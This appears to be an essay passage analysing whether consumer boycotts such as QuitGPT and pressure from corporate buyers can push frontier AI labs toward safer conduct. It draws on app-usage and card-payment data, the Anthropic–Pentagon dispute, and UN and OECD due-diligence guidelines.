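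A boycott in Israel had a simpler aim, which was to lower the price of cottage cheese. In the summer of 2011, people organised on Facebook to stop buying this staple food, which had become much more expensive since the government stopped controlling its price. *Consumers' Activism* (2017), by the economists Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel, found that demand dropped at once and that the price soon fell and stayed low for years. The price was lower than the change in shoppers' behaviour could explain, so the economists suggested that the producers also feared regulation and lawsuits. It helped the organisers that anyone could check the price on the shelf, and that the boycott covered every brand, so nobody could comply by switching to another one.

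The American food company Goya had almost the opposite experience. In July 2020 its chief executive praised President Trump, Trump's opponents called for a boycott, and his supporters responded with a buycott. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu compared the online argument with what households bought. The boycott dominated social media, but Goya's sales rose, largely because people in strongly Republican areas bought its products for the first time. The increase disappeared within weeks.

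Companies can also respond without giving campaigners what they asked for. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted firms publicise unrelated good deeds, which dilutes the accusation without answering it. A clothing company accused of underpaying its workers might announce a gift to a children's hospital. Other research has found that companies give less to political campaigns after a boycott, and that politicians return a larger share of those donations. Campaigns against companies have done better when the target was well known and the government or the press was pressing for the same change.

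### How QuitGPT grew

The largest test of these ideas on a frontier lab began in early 2026, initially for political reasons. In February, Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, launched a campaign called Resist and Unsubscribe. It asks people to cancel services such as Amazon Prime, Apple Music, Google One and OpenAI's ChatGPT, because it says the technology companies behind them have too much influence over the economy and the president. Its website also lists companies, including Dell and FedEx, that the campaign accuses of helping ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency.

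QuitGPT, a separate campaign, targeted only ChatGPT. It mainly objected to donations from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), Brockman gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, making him its largest donor of 2025, and gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a fund that backs AI deregulation. Galloway's website recommends QuitGPT to people who want to do only one thing, and repeats the organisers' view that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy.

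Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that followed. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for the American military. In late February the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's models, and Amodei refused. Trump said he would order federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Within hours of the talks breaking down, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

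QuitGPT accused OpenAI of agreeing to mass surveillance and "killer robots" for profit, and called a protest outside the company's headquarters for 3 March. It told people to move to smaller, more private services such as Lumo, or to Claude or Google's Gemini. Recommending Gemini conflicted with Galloway's campaign, which was asking people to cancel their Google subscriptions.

The organisers' published numbers are hard to compare:

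| When | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 17,000 | Pledges |
| Start of March | 1.5 million | People who had cancelled, signed up on the website or shared boycott messages |
| Later in March | 2.5 million | "Users" who had boycotted ChatGPT, in some news reports |
| June | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel ChatGPT |

The 1.5 million included people who had only shared a post, some of whom may never have used ChatGPT. Cripps, in *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy*, describes the 2.5 million as users who boycotted ChatGPT, but if the organisers were still counting the same way, most of them may have kept their accounts. The June figure is lower because it counts only pledges. People who pledged did not necessarily cancel, and those who used the free version had no payment to cancel.

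Catastrophic risk was at most a minor theme of the campaign. Weapons that kill without human oversight are a safety issue, and Brockman's gift to Leading the Future was about how strictly governments should regulate AI. But QuitGPT did not ask OpenAI to train its models more slowly, and someone who moved to Gemini or Claude, as it suggested, was still paying a frontier lab. By June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) was describing a youth-led movement worried about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. The campaign can therefore show whether customers can put pressure on a lab, but not whether they can slow one down.

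### What independent data show

The best-known number from the boycott comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to about four times the previous day's number. One-star reviews rose 775%.

These percentages exaggerate the damage, because few people uninstall a popular app on an ordinary day, so even a fourfold increase can be a small number of people. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than in the previous week, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on the Monday. Visits to the website fell further, to 17% below the previous week. Uninstalling the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so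 some people who deleted it may have kept paying.

Two tracking companies disagree even on whether American downloads of ChatGPT rose or fell on Sunday 1 March. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites Sensor Tower's estimate of a 5% fall and Similarweb's estimate of a rise of almost 4%, to about 312,000.

Claude gained users and revenue. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th among free iPhone apps in the United States on 28 January and first a month later. On 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day, which is better evidence than downloads that people were moving their money. But part of that increase came before news of OpenAI's agreement had spread, when most people had heard only about Anthropic's refusal. Customers were rewarding Anthropic as much as punishing OpenAI, so the episode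 was partly a buycott. Claude's gains were also small relative to ChatGPT's mobile audience, which was 60 times the size of Claude's.

Claude had been growing before the dispute and had spent most of February among the 20 most popular free apps. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* cites an analysis of card payments by about 28 million Americans, which found that new subscribers rose most steeply from late January through February. Most of that period came before OpenAI's agreement, though it included news coverage of Anthropic's argument with the Pentagon. New products and a successful advertising campaign were also bringing in customers. But the growth lasted. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that the number of people paying for Claude had risen 75% since January.

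ChatGPT's share of the market was falling long before anyone called a boycott. Among the seven leading chatbot apps in the United States, its share fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Google gained most of what OpenAI lost, with Gemini's share nearly doubling to 25%, although Google had not refused the Pentagon anything. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) noted in June that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. In July the trade magazine AdNews published an opinion piece about a drop in ChatGPT's paid subscriptions, so some of the loss may have lasted.

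The boycott did not show in OpenAI's total revenue, which almost tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If all 700,000 people who had pledged by June had been paying $20 a month and had left, OpenAI would have lost $42 million a quarter, about 0.4% of its third-quarter revenue. The same calculation for 2.5 million people gives a loss of 1.5%.

### What OpenAI changed

eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Altman wrote in response that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the agreement. He said he would amend the contract to state that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and he urged the government to let Anthropic work with official agencies again.

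This is what King's research would predict. The boycott was widely covered in the news, and OpenAI was already losing market share. Its reputation was also getting worse. Pulsar, a company that analyses online conversation, scored how positively people were talking about each lab, and OpenAI's score fell from 55.5 to 49.3 out of 100 while Anthropic's rose from 61.2 to 63.9. Altman apologised within days, well before lost subscriptions could have affected OpenAI's accounts. But customers were not the only critics of the agreement, so we can't tell how much of his response was due to them.

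The concession was also limited. It dealt with surveillance of Americans but did little about autonomous weapons, the other half of QuitGPT's complaint about the agreement. OpenAI kept the contract. The protest did not deter other companies from military work either, since the Pentagon later signed agreements with seven AI companies, according to PYMNTS.

OpenAI's response to QuitGPT is weak evidence that a similar protest would make it slow down. A lab can add a sentence to a contract without giving up much money or falling behind its rivals, but delaying its next model could mean doing both.

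### What card payments show

App data cannot show who stopped paying. Credit and debit card records come closer. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses records covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the main estimates use 82 million of these people because the study drops any month in which a person made fewer than 20 transactions. Someone with so few may do most of their spending on another card.

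In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI (the maker of Grok), including 2.4% who paid OpenAI and 0.5% who paid Anthropic. Nearly all of these customers were on plans costing $30 a month or less. These figures exclude free users and business accounts, and may miss people who subscribe through Apple's or Google's app stores.

Few subscribers stay for long. Between 20% and 45% of a lab's customers are still paying after a year, depending on the lab. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, gives more detail about first-time subscribers:

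| Still paying after | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% |

Netflix and Spotify keep roughly 70% of their customers for a year in the same data.

The abstract and introduction of the paper link switching to the release of major new models and do not mention QuitGPT. Anthropic released its Claude 4.6 models in the same month as the Pentagon dispute, so any effect of the boycott is difficult to isolate. According to Faisal, Anthropic's share of consumers tripled between January and April. A better model, an advertising campaign and a moral stand could each explain part of that increase.

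Ordinary departures could also hide a boycott. Faisal puts the 2.9% at about 6 million people, so OpenAI had about 5 million paying customers in this group. If 55% of them leave over a year, about 230,000 leave each month without a boycott. The true figure is probably lower, since people who have stayed a long time are less likely to leave. The 700,000 pledges equal about three months of these ordinary departures. If every pledge had come from a paying American who would otherwise have stayed, the extra departures should be easy to see in payment records. They would be much harder to see if many of the people who pledged used the free version, lived abroad or were about to cancel anyway.

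Economists could test whether the boycott led people to cancel ChatGPT by comparing places with different politics, as the Goya study did. The card records include customers' regions. If cancellations rose in March mainly in strongly Democratic areas and followed their usual pattern in Republican areas, the boycott would be a more likely cause than Anthropic's new models, which were on sale everywhere.

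### Easy to leave and easy to replace

The card study suggests that customers see the leading chatbots as close substitutes and care much more about having an AI service than about which company provides it. Paying for more than one service has become less common as the models have improved, because each can now do most of what the others do. However, a lawyer quoted in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes heavy users as using different services for different jobs.

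This makes a boycott of one lab easy to join. A person who leaves ChatGPT for Claude gives up very little. Anthropic made switching even easier on 2 March, when it advertised a tool for importing saved memories from another chatbot and opened its memory feature to free users, according to DesignRush. Few boycotts of sweatshop clothes or factory-farmed meat have been as convenient to join.

But when customers can easily switch, a lab that loses some can also easily attract others. Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10% price increase would reduce demand by 46%, according to Faisal. If demand responds as strongly to price cuts, a lab that lost 5% of its subscribers to a boycott could attract as many new ones by cutting its price by about 1%, or 22 cents on a $20 subscription. It would then lose about 1% of its subscription revenue instead of 5%. Its rivals might cut their prices too, which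 would make replacing subscribers more expensive. A discount also wouldn't repair any damage to the lab's reputation.

A boycott's effect on the industry's total revenue matters more for catastrophic risk than its effect on one company's revenue. Suppose 100 people cancel a $20-a-month subscription to ChatGPT, 80 of them subscribe to Claude or Gemini at the same price, and 20 stop paying for AI. OpenAI loses $2,000 a month, but the industry loses only $400. If the publicity also persuades 20 people who had never paid for AI to subscribe to Claude at that price, the industry loses nothing.

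There is some evidence for this last possibility. A study of app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025, described by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, found that major launches by one AI company tended to coincide with growth in the whole market and took few users directly from rivals. This suggests that news about one chatbot can bring new people to chatbots in general. It doesn't contradict the finding that paying customers treat the services as substitutes, because downloading a second free app is easier than paying for a second subscription. QuitGPT did not stop people from buying more AI overall. American spending on subscriptions of all kinds was 7.7% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, and Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026) names AI as one of the causes.

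QuitGPT wanted to punish OpenAI in particular, so moving money to other labs was a success by its own standards. For someone worried about catastrophe, the move helps only if the lab that gains is sufficiently safer than the lab that loses. The Pentagon dispute was a poor guide to which lab was safer. Digiday points out that in the same week, Anthropic retreated from its pledge to pause training. People who switched to Claude because of the dispute were paying more attention to Anthropic's stand on surveillance and weapons than to this retreat, which bore much more directly on the risk of catastrophe.

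### What a boycott over the pace of development would need

A campaign to slow frontier development would need a demand as clear as a lower price for cottage cheese. "Make AI safe" is too vague, because a lab could say it was already doing so. A lab could also respond as the companies in McDonnell and King's research did, perhaps by funding university research on AI safety while continuing its own work at the same speed. A demand that outside reviewers approve each new training run would make such responses harder.

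The organisers would also have to choose the right demand. Customers could win a six-week delay to pretraining like Anthropic's and start paying again, having gained only two or three days by the AI Futures Project's estimate. Limits on how labs use new models in their own research would probably achieve more, though they would be harder to explain in a slogan.

Then customers would need a way to check that the labs had complied. Shoppers in Israel could read a price label, and reporters could visit a factory in Indonesia, but nobody outside a lab can see what it is training. A gap between releases doesn't prove that development has slowed, because a lab could keep a new model to itself and use it to build the next one. Inspectors would need to see records of how the lab used its computers and which models its researchers worked with. Without those records, customers would have only the lab's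 word, and each lab would have reason to suspect that its rivals were cheating.

The boycott would also have to cover every lab that refused the demand, since otherwise it would mostly move money from one lab to another. This conflicts with QuitGPT's advice to keep a boycott narrow and easy. Leaving ChatGPT was easy because Claude and Gemini were available, and a boycott of all three would require people to give up frontier chatbots. Judging from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, most users would lose little by doing so, but the people who value the tools most are also the most likely to be paying for them. Exempting any lab that met the demand would at least leave them a chatbot to switch to.

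As a less demanding tactic, customers could keep their current service but promise not to switch or upgrade to any new frontier model until its developer had met the demand. Labs would gain less from releasing a more powerful model, which is the behaviour the boycott is trying to discourage. This would work only if customers could choose their model, and many subscribers get the new one automatically.

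The organisers should also expect opposition. People who want faster AI development, or want American labs to stay ahead of China, could respond with a buycott, as Trump's supporters did for Goya. The organisers would need to measure the effect on payments rather than count how many people shared a message.

Consumers also have less power over the labs than they used to. According to Egan and colleagues, they supplied about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026, and by November businesses supplied most of it. Consumers supply about 20% of Anthropic's revenue. If a tenth of each company's paying consumers cancelled, and those consumers spent an average amount, Anthropic would lose about 2% of its revenue and OpenAI less than 5%.

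## Whether corporate buyers bear more responsibility

A company that spends $1 million a year with a lab arguably bears more responsibility than 4,200 subscribers who together spend the same amount. Each subscriber accepts the same terms, while the company makes a single decision, employs people who can investigate a supplier, and can ask for different terms before it signs.

The strongest part of this argument is that corporate buyers can more reasonably be expected to investigate a lab. A bank's security staff will usually question a software supplier before giving it customers' records. They could also ask a lab what precautions it takes before training a more powerful model, and who outside the lab checks them. An individual subscriber could look into the same things, but it would be unreasonable to expect days of research from someone who wants help planning meals.

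The argument from size applies to fewer companies, since losing a million-dollar customer would hardly matter to a large lab. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by the equivalent of about 235 such customers a day, fast enough to make up for losing one in about six minutes.

Companies also have an excuse that subscribers lack. Managers spend their shareholders' money, and the shareholders may not want them to give up a useful tool to protect strangers. But managers usually have wide discretion over suppliers, and few people would accept this excuse from a company that bought from a factory using forced labour. Negotiating a clause is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI. And a customer could ask Anthropic for more caution without asking it to betray its investors, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders'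 financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects.

Competition is a better excuse, because a bank that refuses to use AI may lose business to banks that use it. This is much less of a problem if the banks act together. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) accepts that one company may be unable to make AI developers change, but argues that a group has more influence, especially since many companies buy from the same developers. Competition law usually allows companies to ask for the same safety standard, but it might prohibit an agreement to stop buying from a particular lab.

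### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

The best-known rules on a company's responsibility for its suppliers are the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011. They apply to companies of every size but call for more elaborate procedures at large ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has similar guidelines for multinational companies. In February 2026 it published guidance on applying them to AI. OECD members, 17 other governments and the European Union support this guidance. Neither set of rules is legally binding.

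A company that follows them looks for harms it might be involved in, including harms that haven't happened yet, and deals with the most serious first. What it should do about each one depends on how it is involved:

| Involvement | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own actions do the harm | Stop or prevent it, and repair any damage |
| Contributing | The company does the harm together with others, or helps or encourages someone else to do it | Stop contributing, press the others to stop, and help repair the damage |
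| Directly linked | A business partner does the harm, and the company's products, services or operations are connected with it | Press the partner to stop |

In one example from the OECD guidance, a firm sells software that monitors workers' moods to a company with a record of illegal union-busting, which uses it to decide whom to sack. The seller contributes to that harm. In another, a firm building a system to detect skin cancer buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer mentally from looking at them. The buyer is directly linked to the harm, and may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing about it.

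A company counts as contributing to a harm only if it plays a substantial part in it. Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017) explains that a company that is only directly linked to the harm doesn't have to help repair the damage.

A directly linked company should first use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the partner does. If it has too little, it should try to get more, for example by joining with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing any harm that would do. John Ruggie, who led the work on the UN principles, wrote in a letter about supply chains in general that ending the relationship must be an option for severe abuses when there is no progress within a reasonable time (Ruggie, 2016).

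The rules let a company stay longer with a partner that supplies something essential it can't reasonably get elsewhere, but the company must show that it is still trying to reduce the harm and must accept any damage to its reputation. The more severe the harm, the sooner it needs to see a change. The OECD thinks developers of general-purpose AI may be "difficult or impossible to disengage from". That may be true of frontier labs as a group, but it is less convincing for any single lab, since a customer can often switch to a rival.

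### A bank, a software firm and a cloud provider

Suppose a bank pays a lab $1 million a year and uses its model to decide who gets a loan. If the model turns people down because of their ethnicity, the bank causes that harm. But the bank's part in the risk of catastrophe is much smaller. If the lab is Anthropic, $1 million is about 0.0015% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. That is hard to call a substantial contribution, so the bank is at most directly linked to the risk.

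It is doubtful that a bank using a lab's current model is linked to harm from a model the lab has yet to build, because the bank isn't using the thing that would do the harm. Workers who label skin-cancer images, by contrast, suffer while making something the buyer uses. The bank is more like a shop that sells a manufacturer's shirts, which isn't obviously linked to accidents in the same manufacturer's shoe factory. The link is stronger if the bank's contract covers each new model as the lab releases it, because the dangerous model could then become part of the bank's operations.

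A software firm that builds the lab's model into an accounting program is in a similar position to the bank, except that it also passes on money from its own customers. If it became as large a customer as one of Anthropic's five biggest, it would be hard to call its contribution trivial. The firm is also responsible for what it sells. If it removed the lab's safety filters and sold access to a group known to be seeking biological weapons, it would contribute to any attack that followed.

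Cloud providers are the corporate buyers most likely to be contributing to the risks, because they rent labs the computers on which they train new models. Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised a total of at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Without such suppliers, Anthropic would develop models much more slowly. A provider could insist on an outside safety review before renting out computers for a large training run. But it might lose the business to another provider, and a condition from Google would look suspicious because Google is also a rival lab. A provider's responsibility comes mostly from what it supplies to the lab, and much less from what it buys.

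### Whether the rules cover catastrophic risk

The basic structure of these rules does not exclude a catastrophe. The rules cover possible harms as well as actual ones, and a catastrophe would violate the right to life on an enormous scale. Both the UN and the OECD judge severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Human extinction would be the most severe harm on all three measures.

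The OECD also tells developers to consider risks that are unlikely but very severe, and lists help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among high-risk uses of AI. For frontier development, it suggests that a developer that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one. A customer that wanted to press a lab on catastrophic risk could therefore cite guidance that governments have already endorsed.

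But most of the examples concern more ordinary harms, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. The Human Rights Council report is mainly about AI built for particular tasks and does not directly cover how developers build it. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the OECD for giving too few examples of the harms AI can cause. A bank's compliance officer who read these documents would learn a lot about checking a hiring tool but much less about judging whether a lab might lose control of a future model.

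The rules also let a company decide which risks to address first, as long as it can defend its choice. A bank could reasonably start with unfair loan decisions, which it controls, and leave catastrophic risk until later, but never addressing that risk would be harder to defend. The rules also require companies that cause or contribute to harm to repair it, which would be impossible after extinction, so companies can only address that risk through prevention.

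Under the UN principles, a company also can't offset a failure to respect human rights in its own business by supporting them in other ways. On this view, a company that contributes to a catastrophic risk can't excuse itself by donating to AI safety research. It might have a better excuse if the research directly reduced the risk from the lab it buys from.

### Safer factories and cage-free eggs

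Two earlier campaigns changed an industry by working through its corporate customers. After Rana Plaza collapsed in 2013, clothing brands and international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories with roughly 2 million workers. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published their findings. Brands had to help make sure their suppliers could afford repairs, and they had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them.

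Unlike most promises about supply chains, the Accord was legally binding. Unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs quickly enough, and one paid $2.3 million to settle. By 2019 factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

Campaigners for cage-free eggs in the United States also concentrated on large buyers. They asked supermarkets, restaurant chains and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and threatened bad publicity if they refused. McDonald's agreed in 2015 to switch within ten years, and finished early. It was using about 2 billion eggs a year in the country, roughly what 7 million Americans eat, and persuading one company was much easier than persuading that many shoppers.

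The share of American laying hens kept without cages rose from about 6% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024. Corporate pledges don't explain all the increase, because several states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Some supermarket chains missed their deadlines, partly because many shoppers kept buying cheaper eggs.

Both campaigns made demands that were easy to check, since an inspector can see whether a factory has fire doors or a barn has cages. A similar agreement between AI customers would face the same inspection problem as a boycott. The customers would also have less leverage, because the clothing brands were much bigger than the factories, which often depended on a few of them, whereas a frontier lab is bigger than most of its customers and depends on hardly any of them.

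Corporate buyers could have more influence by acting together. If the 250 or so companies that each spend more than $10 million a year with Anthropic made the same demand, the lab would find it very hard to ignore. Campaigners could start by lobbying companies with famous brands to protect, as the egg campaigns did. Like a boycott, though, the demand would have to cover all the frontier labs.

### What a contract could require

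According to Kahn, much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or stop with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering lower prices to companies that commit to minimum payments over several years. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate.

A company has the most leverage just before it signs a long contract, because the lab still wants its commitment. It could then ask for a safety condition as well as a discount. Suppose a lab offers 10% off to a company that commits to $1 million a year for three years. The company might accept 8% instead, giving up $20,000 a year, in return for the right to leave without penalty if the lab trains a more powerful model without an outside review.

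The OECD similarly suggests writing expectations into contracts and making future orders depend on a supplier's conduct. A right to end the contract would be easier to enforce than a promise to develop AI safely, because the buyer and the lab might never agree on what "safely" means. The buyer would still need to know whether the review had taken place, so the contract should require the lab to disclose this.

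Widder and Wong discuss "choosy" customers, who routinely ask software suppliers where their data came from and whether they paid its labellers properly. They think governments would be easier to turn into choosy customers than private companies would be. They also mention critics who doubt that asking for more documents changes suppliers' behaviour much. A customer that buys whatever the answers are has no effect on the lab, though it can no longer claim ignorance.

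No customer is widely known to have made a contract with a frontier lab conditional on how the lab handles catastrophic risk. Some may have done so privately, since companies usually keep such contracts confidential, but other customers couldn't learn from a secret condition what they could ask for.

### The Pentagon's demand

In the best-known case of a large customer trying to change a lab's rules, the customer wanted to loosen them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in January 2026, when Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After the company refused to drop these limits, the department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered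 staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal judge ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make an example of the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court, applying a different law, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge objected that the law was not meant for a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

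In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

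The dispute shows that even a large contract may matter little to a lab. Government agencies supply less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), so the company could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The greater threat, which Anthropic warned investors about, was that the government's hostility would put off other customers. A bank that paid the same amount could threaten to leave, but it couldn't declare the lab a security risk.

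The Pentagon could also turn to OpenAI, which was willing to supply it. A customer that wants stricter rules can make the same threat to leave, but the threat is much less credible if no other lab offers those rules, unless the customer is prepared to do without frontier AI.

Corporate customers who gain more influence over labs may not use it for safety. A software company might press a lab to release models sooner, or to remove a filter that annoys the company's users. A lab that gives in to its largest customers could become less safe as they gain leverage. Buyers with safety concerns therefore have a reason to speak up, since the lab will hear from the others anyway.

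### Who is responsible inside the company

A company relies on its employees to read risk reports and sign contracts, and each of them can say someone else was responsible. Executives can say they relied on the purchasing department, which can say it followed their instructions, and other employees can say they used the tool they were given.

To prevent this, the UN principles require that senior managers approve the company's policy and that particular people be responsible for carrying it out. The OECD adds that these people should include staff whose decisions are most likely to raise or lower the risk, such as purchasing staff.

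The executive who signs the contract has the greatest responsibility, because she can refuse the deal, ask for different terms or order further checks. By Lepora and Goodin's tests, she acts voluntarily and is in a position to know what the lab is doing. Competition may limit her choices, but she can still ask questions. She also remains responsible if she delegates the research to others, particularly if she tells them to look only at price and performance.

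A purchasing officer has less authority than the executive who approves the purchase, but may know more about the lab. If he finds out that the lab has dropped a safety commitment, he should tell her even if nobody asked him to. Once he has, most of the responsibility for going ahead is hers. He will find it harder to raise a problem if his bonus depends only on how much money he saves, and whoever designed the bonus shares the blame when he keeps quiet.

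A programmer can start using a model on a pay-by-use plan and build it into a product before anyone at the company reviews the supplier. By the time the bill reaches $1 million, switching may be expensive. The programmer probably didn't foresee this, so managers are mainly at fault for not setting a rule on when such an experiment needed approval.

An employee whose manager tells her to use an AI tool has the best excuse. If a company with 2,000 employees spends $1 million on AI for its staff, it spends $500 on each, about twice what a subscriber pays in a year. But the employee might lose her job if she refused to use it, whereas a subscriber can cancel. She still has some choice about how much she uses it. When the company pays by use, she adds more to the bill if she asks the most expensive model to rewrite every email than if she uses it only for required work.

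An employee of a corporate buyer can also object. The OECD recommends that companies have a procedure for staff to raise concerns, and if her employer has one, she could use it to ask whether anyone has examined the lab's safety record. If she belongs to a union, it could ask on behalf of all its members, with less risk to her job.
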